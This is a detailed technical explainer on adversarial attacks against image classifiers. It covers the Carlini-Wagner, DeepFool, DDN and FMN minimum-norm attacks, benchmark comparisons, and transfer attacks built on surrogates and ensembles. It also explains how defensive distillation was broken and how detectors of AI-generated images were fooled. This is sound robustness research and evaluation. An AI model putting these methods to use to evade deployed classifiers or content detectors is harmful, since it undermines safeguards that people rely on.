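1. Write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98.
2. Choose a value of c and use Adam to adjust the w values until the sum of the squared L2 distance and c·f stops falling.
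3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c. If it doesn't, try a larger one. Repeat this as a binary search and keep the closest adversarial example.
4. Multiply each pixel by 255 and round it to a whole number, so that the result is a real image file.

Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much sooner. The search still takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, a total of 200,000 steps per image. They ran this many for completeness; 1,000 steps per value came within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time. They also suggest restarting from random points no further from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

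Rounding can undo an attack whose changes are smaller than 1/255, though it hardly affects one that moves every pixel by 0.1. When rounding spoiled a result, Carlini and Wagner repaired it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed.

The full attack also has a confidence parameter κ, which replaces the 0 in f with −κ. With κ = 0, the search stops trying to raise the target class's logit relative to the others once it matches the highest of them. With κ = 20, it continues until the target's logit leads by 20. This makes the change larger but the misclassification more confident, which helps when the attacker wants to fool a different model.

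### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven choices of f with three ways of keeping pixels valid: the tanh variable, clipping the image after each step (projected descent), and clipping it inside the objective. The table gives the mean L2 change on MNIST for randomly chosen target classes, with the success rate in brackets.

| Objective f | tanh variable | Clipping in the objective | Projected descent |
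|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap in probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Smoothed gap in probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| 0.5 minus target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Gap in logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
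| Smoothed gap in logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks. The probability gap's mean of 3.22 leaves out the 56% of cases in which the attack failed, so it is no better than the logit gap's 3.47.

Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three. They name cross-entropy as the worst, but their figures don't support that. Cross-entropy always succeeded, and its changes were about 25% longer than the logit gap's under the tanh variable, while three of the probability-based objectives often failed. Cross-entropy was still a poor choice, though earlier papers had mostly recommended it.

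With cross-entropy or the probabilities, no single c suits the whole path. The target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, so the logit gap has a fairly steady gradient. The softmax turns that steady rise into a curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. For cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about 500,000 times too large near the boundary, and the search no longer keeps the distance small.

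The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. With the logit gap, projected descent did slightly better than the tanh variable, but Carlini and Wagner preferred tanh for a practical reason. Projected descent clips pixels after each step, which interferes with optimisers that use information from past steps, such as Adam. With clipping inside the objective, a pixel that has moved well past 1 has a zero gradient and may never return to the valid range.

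### The L0 and L∞ versions

Counting changed pixels gives no gradient, so the L0 attack eliminates pixels one at a time. It runs the L2 attack on all the pixels, then estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f by multiplying the change by the pixel's gradient. It fixes the pixel with the lowest estimate at its original value and runs the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the last solution. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. Eliminating the pixel with the smallest change instead led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

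The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so its gradient is misleading. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.500 and 0.499. A penalty on the norm reduces the first change but not the second, so the classification term can raise the second to 0.501. On the next step the two pixels swap roles, and the search can go back and forth like this without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change that exceeds a threshold τ, which holds down all the large changes together. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time the attack keeps every change below it.

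### How close the attacks came

The Carlini and Wagner attacks found an adversarial example for every image and norm. On ImageNet, their untargeted L2 change averaged 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, which also succeeded every time. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, at 0.17 compared with 0.85, but the network there misclassified 20% of images to begin with, and those need no change. The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because it used only images that the network had first classified correctly.

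The L0 version of the attack changed an average of 16 pixels to reach a random target on MNIST. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an earlier method that adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them, needed 45 or 56, depending on whether it used probabilities or logits.

The L∞ attack was less of an advance. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, it needed an average change of 0.0092, while an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method needed only 0.0078. This contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The new attack did better on harder targets. For the class that an ImageNet network ranked least likely, it needed an average change of 0.01 per value, or two to three steps out of 255, while the iterated method needed 0.03.

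### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the Carlini-Wagner loss

Papers often use "CW" for both the Carlini-Wagner attack and its loss. The attack is the minimum-norm search described above, with a penalty, a binary search over c and no fixed budget. The loss is only the gap in logits, and PGD can maximise or minimise such a gap within a fixed ε, just as it does cross-entropy. Croce and Hein ran PGD this way with the margin loss. *AttackBench* distinguishes them by calling the loss "difference of logits".

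Readers who confuse the Carlini-Wagner attack with its loss can misread results. The attack returns a distance for each image and should succeed on nearly all of them, since the size of the change has no limit. PGD with the loss tests whether each image can be misclassified within one fixed ε. A 100% success rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore consistent with a robust accuracy of 50% under "PGD-CW" at 8/255.

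### The defence that hid its gradients

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed as a way to make almost any network robust. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

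Distillation seemed to work very well against earlier attacks, cutting their success rate from 95% to 0.5%, according to Carlini and Wagner. On MNIST, the success rate fell as the temperature T rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

The cause was the scale of the logits. During training, the softmax divides them by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay large at test time, when the softmax no longer divides them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of each MNIST image's logits and found that the average total rose from 5.8 to 482. The network then assigns its predicted class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero, as in the rescaling examples for PGD. DeepFool and the method of Szegedy and colleagues both fail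 for this reason.

JSMA can work from the logits directly, which avoids the zero gradient, but it also failed because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 makes no practical difference to the probabilities, yet JSMA may reject a useful pixel because of it. Distillation magnifies all logit changes, including these irrelevant ones.

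The attack needed only a small repair. The attacker divides the logits by T again, takes the gradient of the softmax output and slightly changes the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

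Carlini and Wagner's new attacks worked without modification because the logit gap does not pass through the softmax. They succeeded on every image in all three norms. With random targets, the mean L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this slightly worse performance, which understates the increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were still far from robust, because the easiest target needed an average change of only 0.36. On MNIST, they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to adversarial examples, even though JSMA's success rate collapsed over the same range. Raising the temperature had made the older attacks fail without moving adversarial examples farther from the original images.

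### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoid the constant c by using the fact that the smallest change has an exact formula when the classifier is linear. If the margin is f(x) and its gradient is w, the shortest L2 path to the boundary is

r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

For the linear classifier above, this gives the step (−0.229, 0.114, −0.057), the same move of length 0.262 as before. This one step reaches the boundary exactly, and DeepFool then makes the total change 2% longer to cross it.

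On a deep network, DeepFool takes the step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to each wrong class and steps towards the closest, which may not be the one with the highest score. For example, a class that trails by 1.0 with a gradient of length 4 is 0.25 away, closer than one that trails by 0.6 with a gradient of length 2, which is 0.30 away. For L∞, DeepFool divides the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values and moves every pixel by that amount, which gives the 0.171 found earlier.

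DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop and found changes averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. The method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 50 seconds per image and averaged 2.4%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed how a poor distance estimate can mislead. They trained a network further on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness during training with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign measurements made the training look more helpful than the DeepFool measurements did, and they did not show the drop in robustness that appeared with DeepFool after the first pass through the data.

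DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change either. Each step moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which after the first step is no longer the original image, so the total change can be larger than necessary. DeepFool also stops at the first wrong label without trying to reduce the change, which helps to explain why its changes on ImageNet were nearly three times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

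### Faster searches: DDN, FAB and FMN

The attack of Rony and colleagues, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps moving closer after the first success but does not need c. It treats the length of the change as a budget that it adjusts at every step:

1. Start at the original image with a radius ε of 1.
2. Take a step of fixed length along the normalised gradient of cross-entropy.
3. If the image before the step was adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
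4. Rescale the whole change to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. Repeat, and return the closest adversarial example seen.

The attack takes the direction of the change from the gradient alone and its length from the label alone. If γ is 0.05, the radius in the linear example takes nearly 30 steps to shrink from 1 to the boundary at 0.262. After that it goes back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of steps, one out and one in, multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius slowly shrinks and the search becomes finer.

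Rony and colleagues report that their attack, DDN, finds changes comparable in size to the Carlini-Wagner attack's with about 100 times fewer iterations. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under 10 minutes and found smaller changes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours. This speed made it possible to use minimum-norm examples in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 67.6% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

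Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), by Croce and Hein, builds on DeepFool and is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary, but it projects both the current point and the original image onto this approximation, then moves to a combination of the two projections. Including the original image's projection corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from that image. Whenever FAB finds an adversarial example, it steps part of the way back towards the original image and searches again from there.

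The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), published in 2021, extends DDN's adjustable radius to L0, L1 and L∞. It uses the gap in logits as its loss instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius with a DeepFool-style estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Both the step size and the adjustment to the radius shrink during the run, so the search settles instead of changing the radius by the same proportion until the end.

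### From distances to accuracy at every budget

A list of smallest distances contains the robust accuracy at every ε. Suppose a classifier gets one of ten images wrong from the start, and an attack finds these distances for the other nine:

0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.52, 0.66, 0.80, 1.10

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. It is 90% at ε = 0, 70% at 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 10% at 1.0. Plotted against ε, it forms a curve that falls from the ordinary accuracy to zero. The whole curve is an upper bound, like any robust accuracy measured by attack. If two attacks give different distances for an image, the evaluator keeps the smaller one.

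The area under the curve equals the mean distance, here 0.454, counting the image that was misclassified from the start as zero. Two models with the same mean may still have very different accuracy at a distance of 0.5. With no limit on the change, an attack should be able to fool any ordinary classifier, so if the curve levels off above zero, the attack is probably faulty.

### What AttackBench found

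*AttackBench* uses these curves to rank attacks. Its reference is the smallest distance any tested attack found for each image. An attack's optimality score is 100% if it matches the reference on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial example within the largest reference distance. In the ten-image example, an attack whose distances were all 10% larger than the reference would score about 94%.

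The implementations of the 20 attacks came from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Each attack could make a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to use some of these passes to find the smallest ε at which they succeeded. They doubled ε after a failure, halved it after a success and then narrowed the range by bisection.

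The table shows L2 scores on three CIFAR-10 models. It gives each attack's best implementation among those that fooled the model on at least 90% of images.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 97.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| FMN | 97.6% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% | 79.0% |
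| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |

On the first two models, every attack except DeepFool scored within about two points of the others. That includes the Carlini-Wagner attack, although the benchmark ran it for fewer steps than usual to fit the allowance. The k-winners-take-all model is a defence that disrupts gradients by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer. FAB and DeepFool still fooled it on most images, but with changes far larger than necessary. Both attacks use the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, so an erratic gradient probably makes them step far past it.

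On average across the five CIFAR-10 models, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first in L2 at 92.9%. In L∞, two versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. A good fixed-budget attack with a simple search over ε can therefore rival attacks designed to find the smallest change. In L0, σ-zero, a newer attack, scored 98.4%, compared with 85.3% for FMN. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

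Differences between implementations were often larger than differences between attacks. On the undefended model, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 96.0% in one library and 65.3% in another. Auto-PGD in L1 scored 90.9% with the original code and about 26% in a library that used five random starts instead of one, because the extra starts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L∞, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97% with the DLR loss, while the original version scored 39.1% with cross-entropy.

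The benchmark may overstate the scores of implementations that failed on many images. One library's L2 version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass on the undefended model and never computed a gradient, so it cannot have attacked anything. It should score zero by the benchmark's definition, but the published results give it 66.2%. The leading attacks do not have this problem because they succeeded on nearly every image.

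## How are adversarial examples made on one model used against another?

A transfer attack takes its gradients from a surrogate model and needs none from the target. It has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate for the same task, either by downloading a public model or by training one.
2. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on the surrogate.
3. Save the result as an ordinary image and submit it to the target.

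The target plays no part in the search, so the attack works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without a suitable public model can train one on labels obtained from the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) queried the target with a small set of images, trained a surrogate on the labels it returned, and used the surrogate to choose which images to send next. For each image x, they computed the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label the target had assigned, and added a new image x + λ·sign(gradient), where λ is a step size. The surrogate's output changes quickly in that direction, so the target's label for the new image shows whether the target changes there too.

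Each round doubles the training set, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds. With 800 queries and a simple logistic regression surrogate, Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%. Classifying digits is an easy task with ten classes, so these query counts are a poor guide to how many queries it would take to imitate a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

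### Why the same change fools two models

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the two models' gradients point partly in the same direction. Let w be the gradient of the target's margin and θ the angle between w and the surrogate's gradient. An L2 step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's margin by about ε·‖w‖·cos θ, while a step along the target's own gradient lowers it by ε·‖w‖. If the cosine is 0.25, the transfer attack needs four times the budget to lower the margin by the same amount. This helps explain why transfer studies on ImageNet often use an L∞ budget of 16/255, while tests of white-box attacks usually use 4/255.

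Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. Transfer also depended on the size of the target's gradients and on how much the surrogate's loss varied when they trained it on different data samples.

Transfer is often much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors, classifiers that separate AI-generated images from real ones. They reported the percentage by which each attack reduced a detector's AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI-generated image a higher score than a random real one. At 16/255, adversarial examples made on a ResNet-style detector reduced the AUROC of a ConvNeXt detector by 90.8%, while examples made on the ConvNeXt detector reduced the ResNet-style detector's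 AUROC by only 7.7%. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so something other than gradient alignment must account for most of that difference.

Another explanation is that the models have learned the same features, including some that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered CIFAR-10 training images until a network assigned them to a different class, then labelled them with that class. In the strictest version, all images of one class were altered towards the next class and given its label, so the object a person would see in each image was consistently paired with the wrong label. A new network trained only on these images still classified about 44% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned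 this from the perturbations, which must therefore contain features useful for classifying real images.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that architectures that learned more from a ResNet-50's perturbations tended to be fooled more often by its adversarial examples. This links the shared features to transfer, though a correlation across a few architectures is weaker evidence than the training experiment. Eddoubi and colleagues' results fit the same account. Attacks on detectors built on CLIP, an image-text model whose features many classifiers reuse, reduced the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but that of two ResNet-style detectors by at most 5.5%. But the CLIP-based detectors share an architecture as well as features, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

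Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the decision boundaries of ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They moved an image along one network's gradient and along a random direction, and mapped the labels that each network gave. The region with the correct label ended in similar places across the networks, even though their gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. The boundaries can agree where the gradients hardly do because gradients describe a network only very close to the image, while a transfer attack with a large budget moves the image much farther.

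### When a stronger attack transfers less

Optimising an adversarial example further on the surrogate does not always make it more effective against the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under common settings. Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. They tested the resulting images on 12 other models: three convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a set of patches) and five defended models.

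The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the images and the other targets on an average of 28.7%. Ten steps of PGD without a random start fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the others on only 21.7%. (These averages leave out the surrogate, which the published averages include.)

The usual explanation is that the longer attack overfits by exploiting details of the surrogate's gradient that other models do not share. A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the iterative attack usually makes a smaller change overall. The one-step attack moves almost every pixel by the full 16/255, while ten steps of 1.6/255 move a pixel that far only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. Eddoubi and colleagues also limited PGD to 10 steps to avoid overfitting, but in their tests, running it for 30 steps changed the average result by at most 4.6 points.

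Minimum-norm attacks can have the opposite problem of stopping too soon. With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack ends close to the surrogate's boundary, so a target whose boundary is slightly farther away still gives the correct label. Suppose the classifier in the earlier linear example, whose boundary was 0.262 from the image, is the surrogate, and the target's boundary is 0.30 away in the same direction. The smallest adversarial example for the surrogate then fails on the target. With κ = 0.2, the wrong class must lead by 0.2, which moves the image 0.8/2.29, or 0.349, past both boundaries. This only helps if the target's boundary lies in roughly the same direction.

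### Changing the PGD loop

Most methods for improving transfer keep PGD's step and projection and change how the attacker obtains the gradient.

**Momentum.** The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, accumulates gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = μ·g⁽ᵗ⁾ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives them all the same weight. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's normalised gradients, suitably scaled, are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. Plain PGD moves the pixel up, down and up again. With momentum, the pixel moves up all three times because the running totals, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, are all positive.

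The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, so it depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels.

The translation-invariant method (TIM) computes the gradient for one image and blurs it. This approximates averaging the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the image, but takes much less computation. The approximation works because a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a shifted image, so the gradient for that image is roughly a shifted copy of the original gradient.

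At a flat maximum, the loss stays high when the image changes slightly, so it may also stay high when the model changes slightly. Some attacks therefore use gradients from points around the current image. Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) adjusts each gradient using the average over its neighbourhood, while maximin expected flatness (MEF) looks for images whose lowest-loss neighbours still have a high loss. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attributes failed transfer to differences in the models' decision boundaries and internal representations. Its attack imitates these differences by perturbing the surrogate's parameters and representations.

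The attacker can also change the surrogate's weights. Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves several sets of weights and attacks them in random order. Adversarial weight tuning adjusts the weights during the attack to make the loss surface smoother. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution of each class.

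Feature attacks try to change the activations of an intermediate layer of the surrogate, because other models are more likely to share that layer's features. Cross-entropy depends on the final layer, which may be specific to the surrogate. Recent feature attacks give more weight to features that matter for the correct class, and the black-box feature-driven attack (BFA) also tries to suppress those that appear specific to the surrogate.

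The table gives the mean success rate of some of these attacks on the 12 targets other than the ResNet-50, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results. Most of the later methods build on MI-FGSM.

| Attack | Main change | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | – | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33% |
| TIM | Blurred gradient | 34% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 46% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from neighbouring points | 49% |
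| BFA | Intermediate features | 69% |
| MEF | Flat maxima | 76% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned surrogate | 86% |
| OPS | Many random transformations and perturbations | 90% |

The differences are large, but they do not measure the value of each idea separately. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing different categories of attack, since an attacker can combine them. The attacks also need different amounts of computation. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while many of the stronger attacks average over several altered copies of the image, and DRA requires extra training.

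Results also vary by target. On average, TIM hardly improves on MI-FGSM, but it raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification. Against Swin, a transformer, it lowered the success rate from 28.1% to 19.0%. An attack tuned on undefended networks may therefore be a poor choice against a defended one.

### Using several surrogates

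An attacker with several surrogates can look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Liu and colleagues introduced this approach by averaging the models' predicted probabilities before computing the loss. Later attacks also average the logits or the losses. In each case, the PGD step follows a combined gradient.

A simple calculation shows why averaging gradients over several surrogates should help adversarial examples transfer. Suppose each network's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and the private parts of different networks are perpendicular. The cosine between any two networks' gradients is then 0.1. If the attacker averages the gradients of nine surrogates, the shared part keeps its length, but the private part shrinks to 3/√9 = 1. The cosine with the target's gradient rises to 0.22. More surrogates could raise it to at most 0.32, because the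 target's gradient has a private part that none of them share.

When Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on the ResNet-50 alone, it fooled the four transformers and five defended models on an average of 28% of images. Using four equally weighted convolutional networks as surrogates raised this to 52%.

More elaborate ways of combining surrogates have a weaker record. Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that equal weights are inferior to methods that adapt the weights or regularise the gradients. On the same nine targets, AdaEA, which adapts the weights, reached 53%, and the Common Weakness Attack, which looks for flat maxima that the surrogates share, reached only 43%. The More Bayesian Attack reached 63%, but its advantage comes from sampling many versions of a surrogate's parameters.

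In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier tests of ensemble attacks were too optimistic. Those tests had not examined how the choice of surrogates affects transfer, how the attacks perform against robust targets, or whether refining an attack with queries to the target is worthwhile. TransferBench varies these conditions, using surrogates with similar or mixed architectures and both robust and non-robust targets. According to Eddoubi and colleagues' summary of the results, simply averaging the surrogates' losses, without any queries, did at least as well as the more complex attacks.

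### Why targeted examples transfer less

Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet networks, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another network. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the correct class's region, whose boundary is largely similar across networks, while the class on the other side varies more. Liu and colleagues transferred a sizeable share of targeted examples for the first time by crafting them against an ensemble of networks.

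Targeted transfer remains much harder, even with newer attacks and 300 steps. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the self-universality attack produced the chosen class on every image when tested on the surrogate, but on no more than 14% of images when tested on any other model. Liu and colleagues' remedy, plain averaging over surrogates, succeeded on fewer than 1% of images against each of the four transformers, so it does not work on every architecture.

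The best of the single-surrogate attacks that change the input was Learn to Transform (L2T), which chooses a combination of image transformations at each step. Its success rate averaged 53% on the 12 other targets. Wang and colleagues instead rank the Everywhere attack first, although it averaged 36%. They also say that attacks designed for targeted use generally do better than general ones, but L2T is a general attack and scored higher than Everywhere. Against the adversarially trained target, both attacks reached the chosen class on only 0.2% of images.

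### What the benchmarks found

Benchmarks show that some of the improvements over earlier work reported in papers on transfer attacks depended on weak comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM performed worse than it. VMI-FGSM averaged 49% on the other targets, while AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts its momentum and step size, reached 35%. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign step with a smoother function, reached 31%, slightly less than ordinary momentum. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), which introduced TA-Bench, had already called for more reasonable and thorough tests of some methods.

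The newer attacks MEF and OPS beat the early baselines by wide margins on nearly every target. But a paper that compares a new attack only with MI-FGSM does little to show whether the attack improves on the best existing method. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that compare an input-transformation attack only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

The leading method depends on which attacks and models a benchmark includes. *BlackboxBench* (2023) ranks the structure invariant attack (SIA) first among untargeted transfer attacks and Bayesian Attack first among targeted ones. SIA applies different transformations to different blocks of the image. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, SIA averaged 69% on the other targets, and several methods beat it.

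The choice of target matters at least as much. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that most benchmarks of black-box attacks use weakly defended targets, and that the benchmarks' conclusions do not hold for more robust models such as those on RobustBench.

The success rates reported by Wang and colleagues can be misleading for robust targets, because their formula counts every wrong answer, including those on images that the target misclassified before the attack. The plain iterative attack appears to fool the adversarially trained target on 39.7% of images but the undefended ViT, a transformer, on only 7.5%. Most stronger attacks raise the adversarially trained model's figure to no more than about 50%. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so much of that 39.7% is probably mistakes the model would make without any attack.

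Practical details can also affect comparisons. The same architecture may have different sets of trained weights, and Wang and colleagues note that newer public weights for the ResNet family are more robust than older ones. Some studies keep adversarial examples as floating-point numbers, which an attacker could not submit as an image file. Converting them to image files may not weaken the attack much, at least with large budgets. When Eddoubi and colleagues stored theirs as PNG files, the measured effect on the detectors changed by at most half a percentage point.

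### A test on detectors of AI-generated images

Eddoubi and colleagues compared three ensemble attacks on seven detectors of AI-generated images. They attacked six detectors together and tested the resulting images on the seventh, holding out each detector in turn. PGD and Auto-PGD both used the average cross-entropy loss. The table gives the mean reduction in AUROC, which they call the attack success rate although it is not a share of images.

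| L∞ budget | PGD | Auto-PGD | Common Weakness Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

At budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, the Common Weakness Attack beat PGD on all seven detectors. At 32/255, the three averages were within 1.2 points, and PGD did better on three detectors. On one of them, PGD reduced the AUROC by 88.9%, compared with 70.9% for the Common Weakness Attack. A large budget leaves less room for attacks to differ, so a test at 32/255 alone would not have shown the Common Weakness Attack's advantage at smaller budgets.

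These results also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found the Common Weakness Attack weaker than plain averaging at 16/255. The two studies used different tasks, surrogates and settings, and neither supports a general ranking.

Attacking six detectors and testing on the seventh may overstate how well the attacks work on unfamiliar models, because the six often include a close relative of the seventh. At 16/255, PGD reduced the AUROC of the held-out detectors by 54.7% to 97.6%. Eddoubi and colleagues also attacked all seven together and tested the images on nine other detectors. The reduction was 20.0% to 81.1% for five detectors that other groups had trained, and 12.6% to 27.7% for four that Eddoubi and colleagues had built on other pretrained networks. Random noise of comparable size had reduced the average AUROC of the original seven by 9.8% to 15.9%, so the attack may have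 done little more than noise would on some of the new detectors.

### Can a transfer attack guarantee success?

Transfer attacks normally offer no assurance that an example made on the surrogate will fool the target. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, claim to provide one for a target that the attacker can query. For each image x, their attack works as follows:

1. Query the target with x and with similar images from a separate collection, 300 images in all.
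2. Train a small surrogate to reproduce the target's answers on these images.
3. Use MI-FGSM to find an adversarial example z for the surrogate, within an L∞ distance δ of x.
4. Query the target with z, and stop if it gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
5. Otherwise, add z and the target's answer to the training set. Restrict the next search to points within t times the distance between the last two candidates, where t is slightly below 1, and return to step 2.

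The proof assumes that, on every training image, the surrogate gives the target's label a probability more than 2ε higher than any other class. Here ε is a confidence constant, not a perturbation budget. The proof also assumes a bound γ on the surrogate's gradient, so that moving an image by less than ε/γ changes each class's probability by less than ε. Such a move reduces the gap between two classes by less than 2ε, so the surrogate's label stays the same.

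Successive candidates get closer together by at least the factor t in each round. Once they are less than ε/γ apart, the surrogate must give the newest candidate the same label as the one before it, and it has learned the earlier one's label from the target. The lemma also assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, so this label is wrong. The target must therefore have misclassified the earlier candidate. The number of rounds needed is about

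ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t)

The lemma relies mainly on the assumption that the attack on the surrogate always succeeds. If the target has no adversarial example within δ, it labels every candidate correctly, and the surrogate learns those labels. Once the search region is small enough, the surrogate must also label everything in it correctly, so the attack on the surrogate fails and the assumption no longer holds. The lemma therefore can't guarantee an adversarial example for an arbitrary target. It shows only that the attack can't succeed on the surrogate and fail on the target indefinitely. Chistyakova and Pautov say that users can check the assumptions in practice, and they leave reducing the dependence on surrogate success to future work.

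The guarantee may also need more rounds than the query budget allows. The experiments used δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, but the paper gives no values for ε or γ. If ε were 0.25 and γ were 50, the bound would be about 320 rounds. Most of the experiments allowed 500 queries per image, and the initial training set used 300 of them. The remaining 200 would be too few for the guarantee to apply, even with one query per round.

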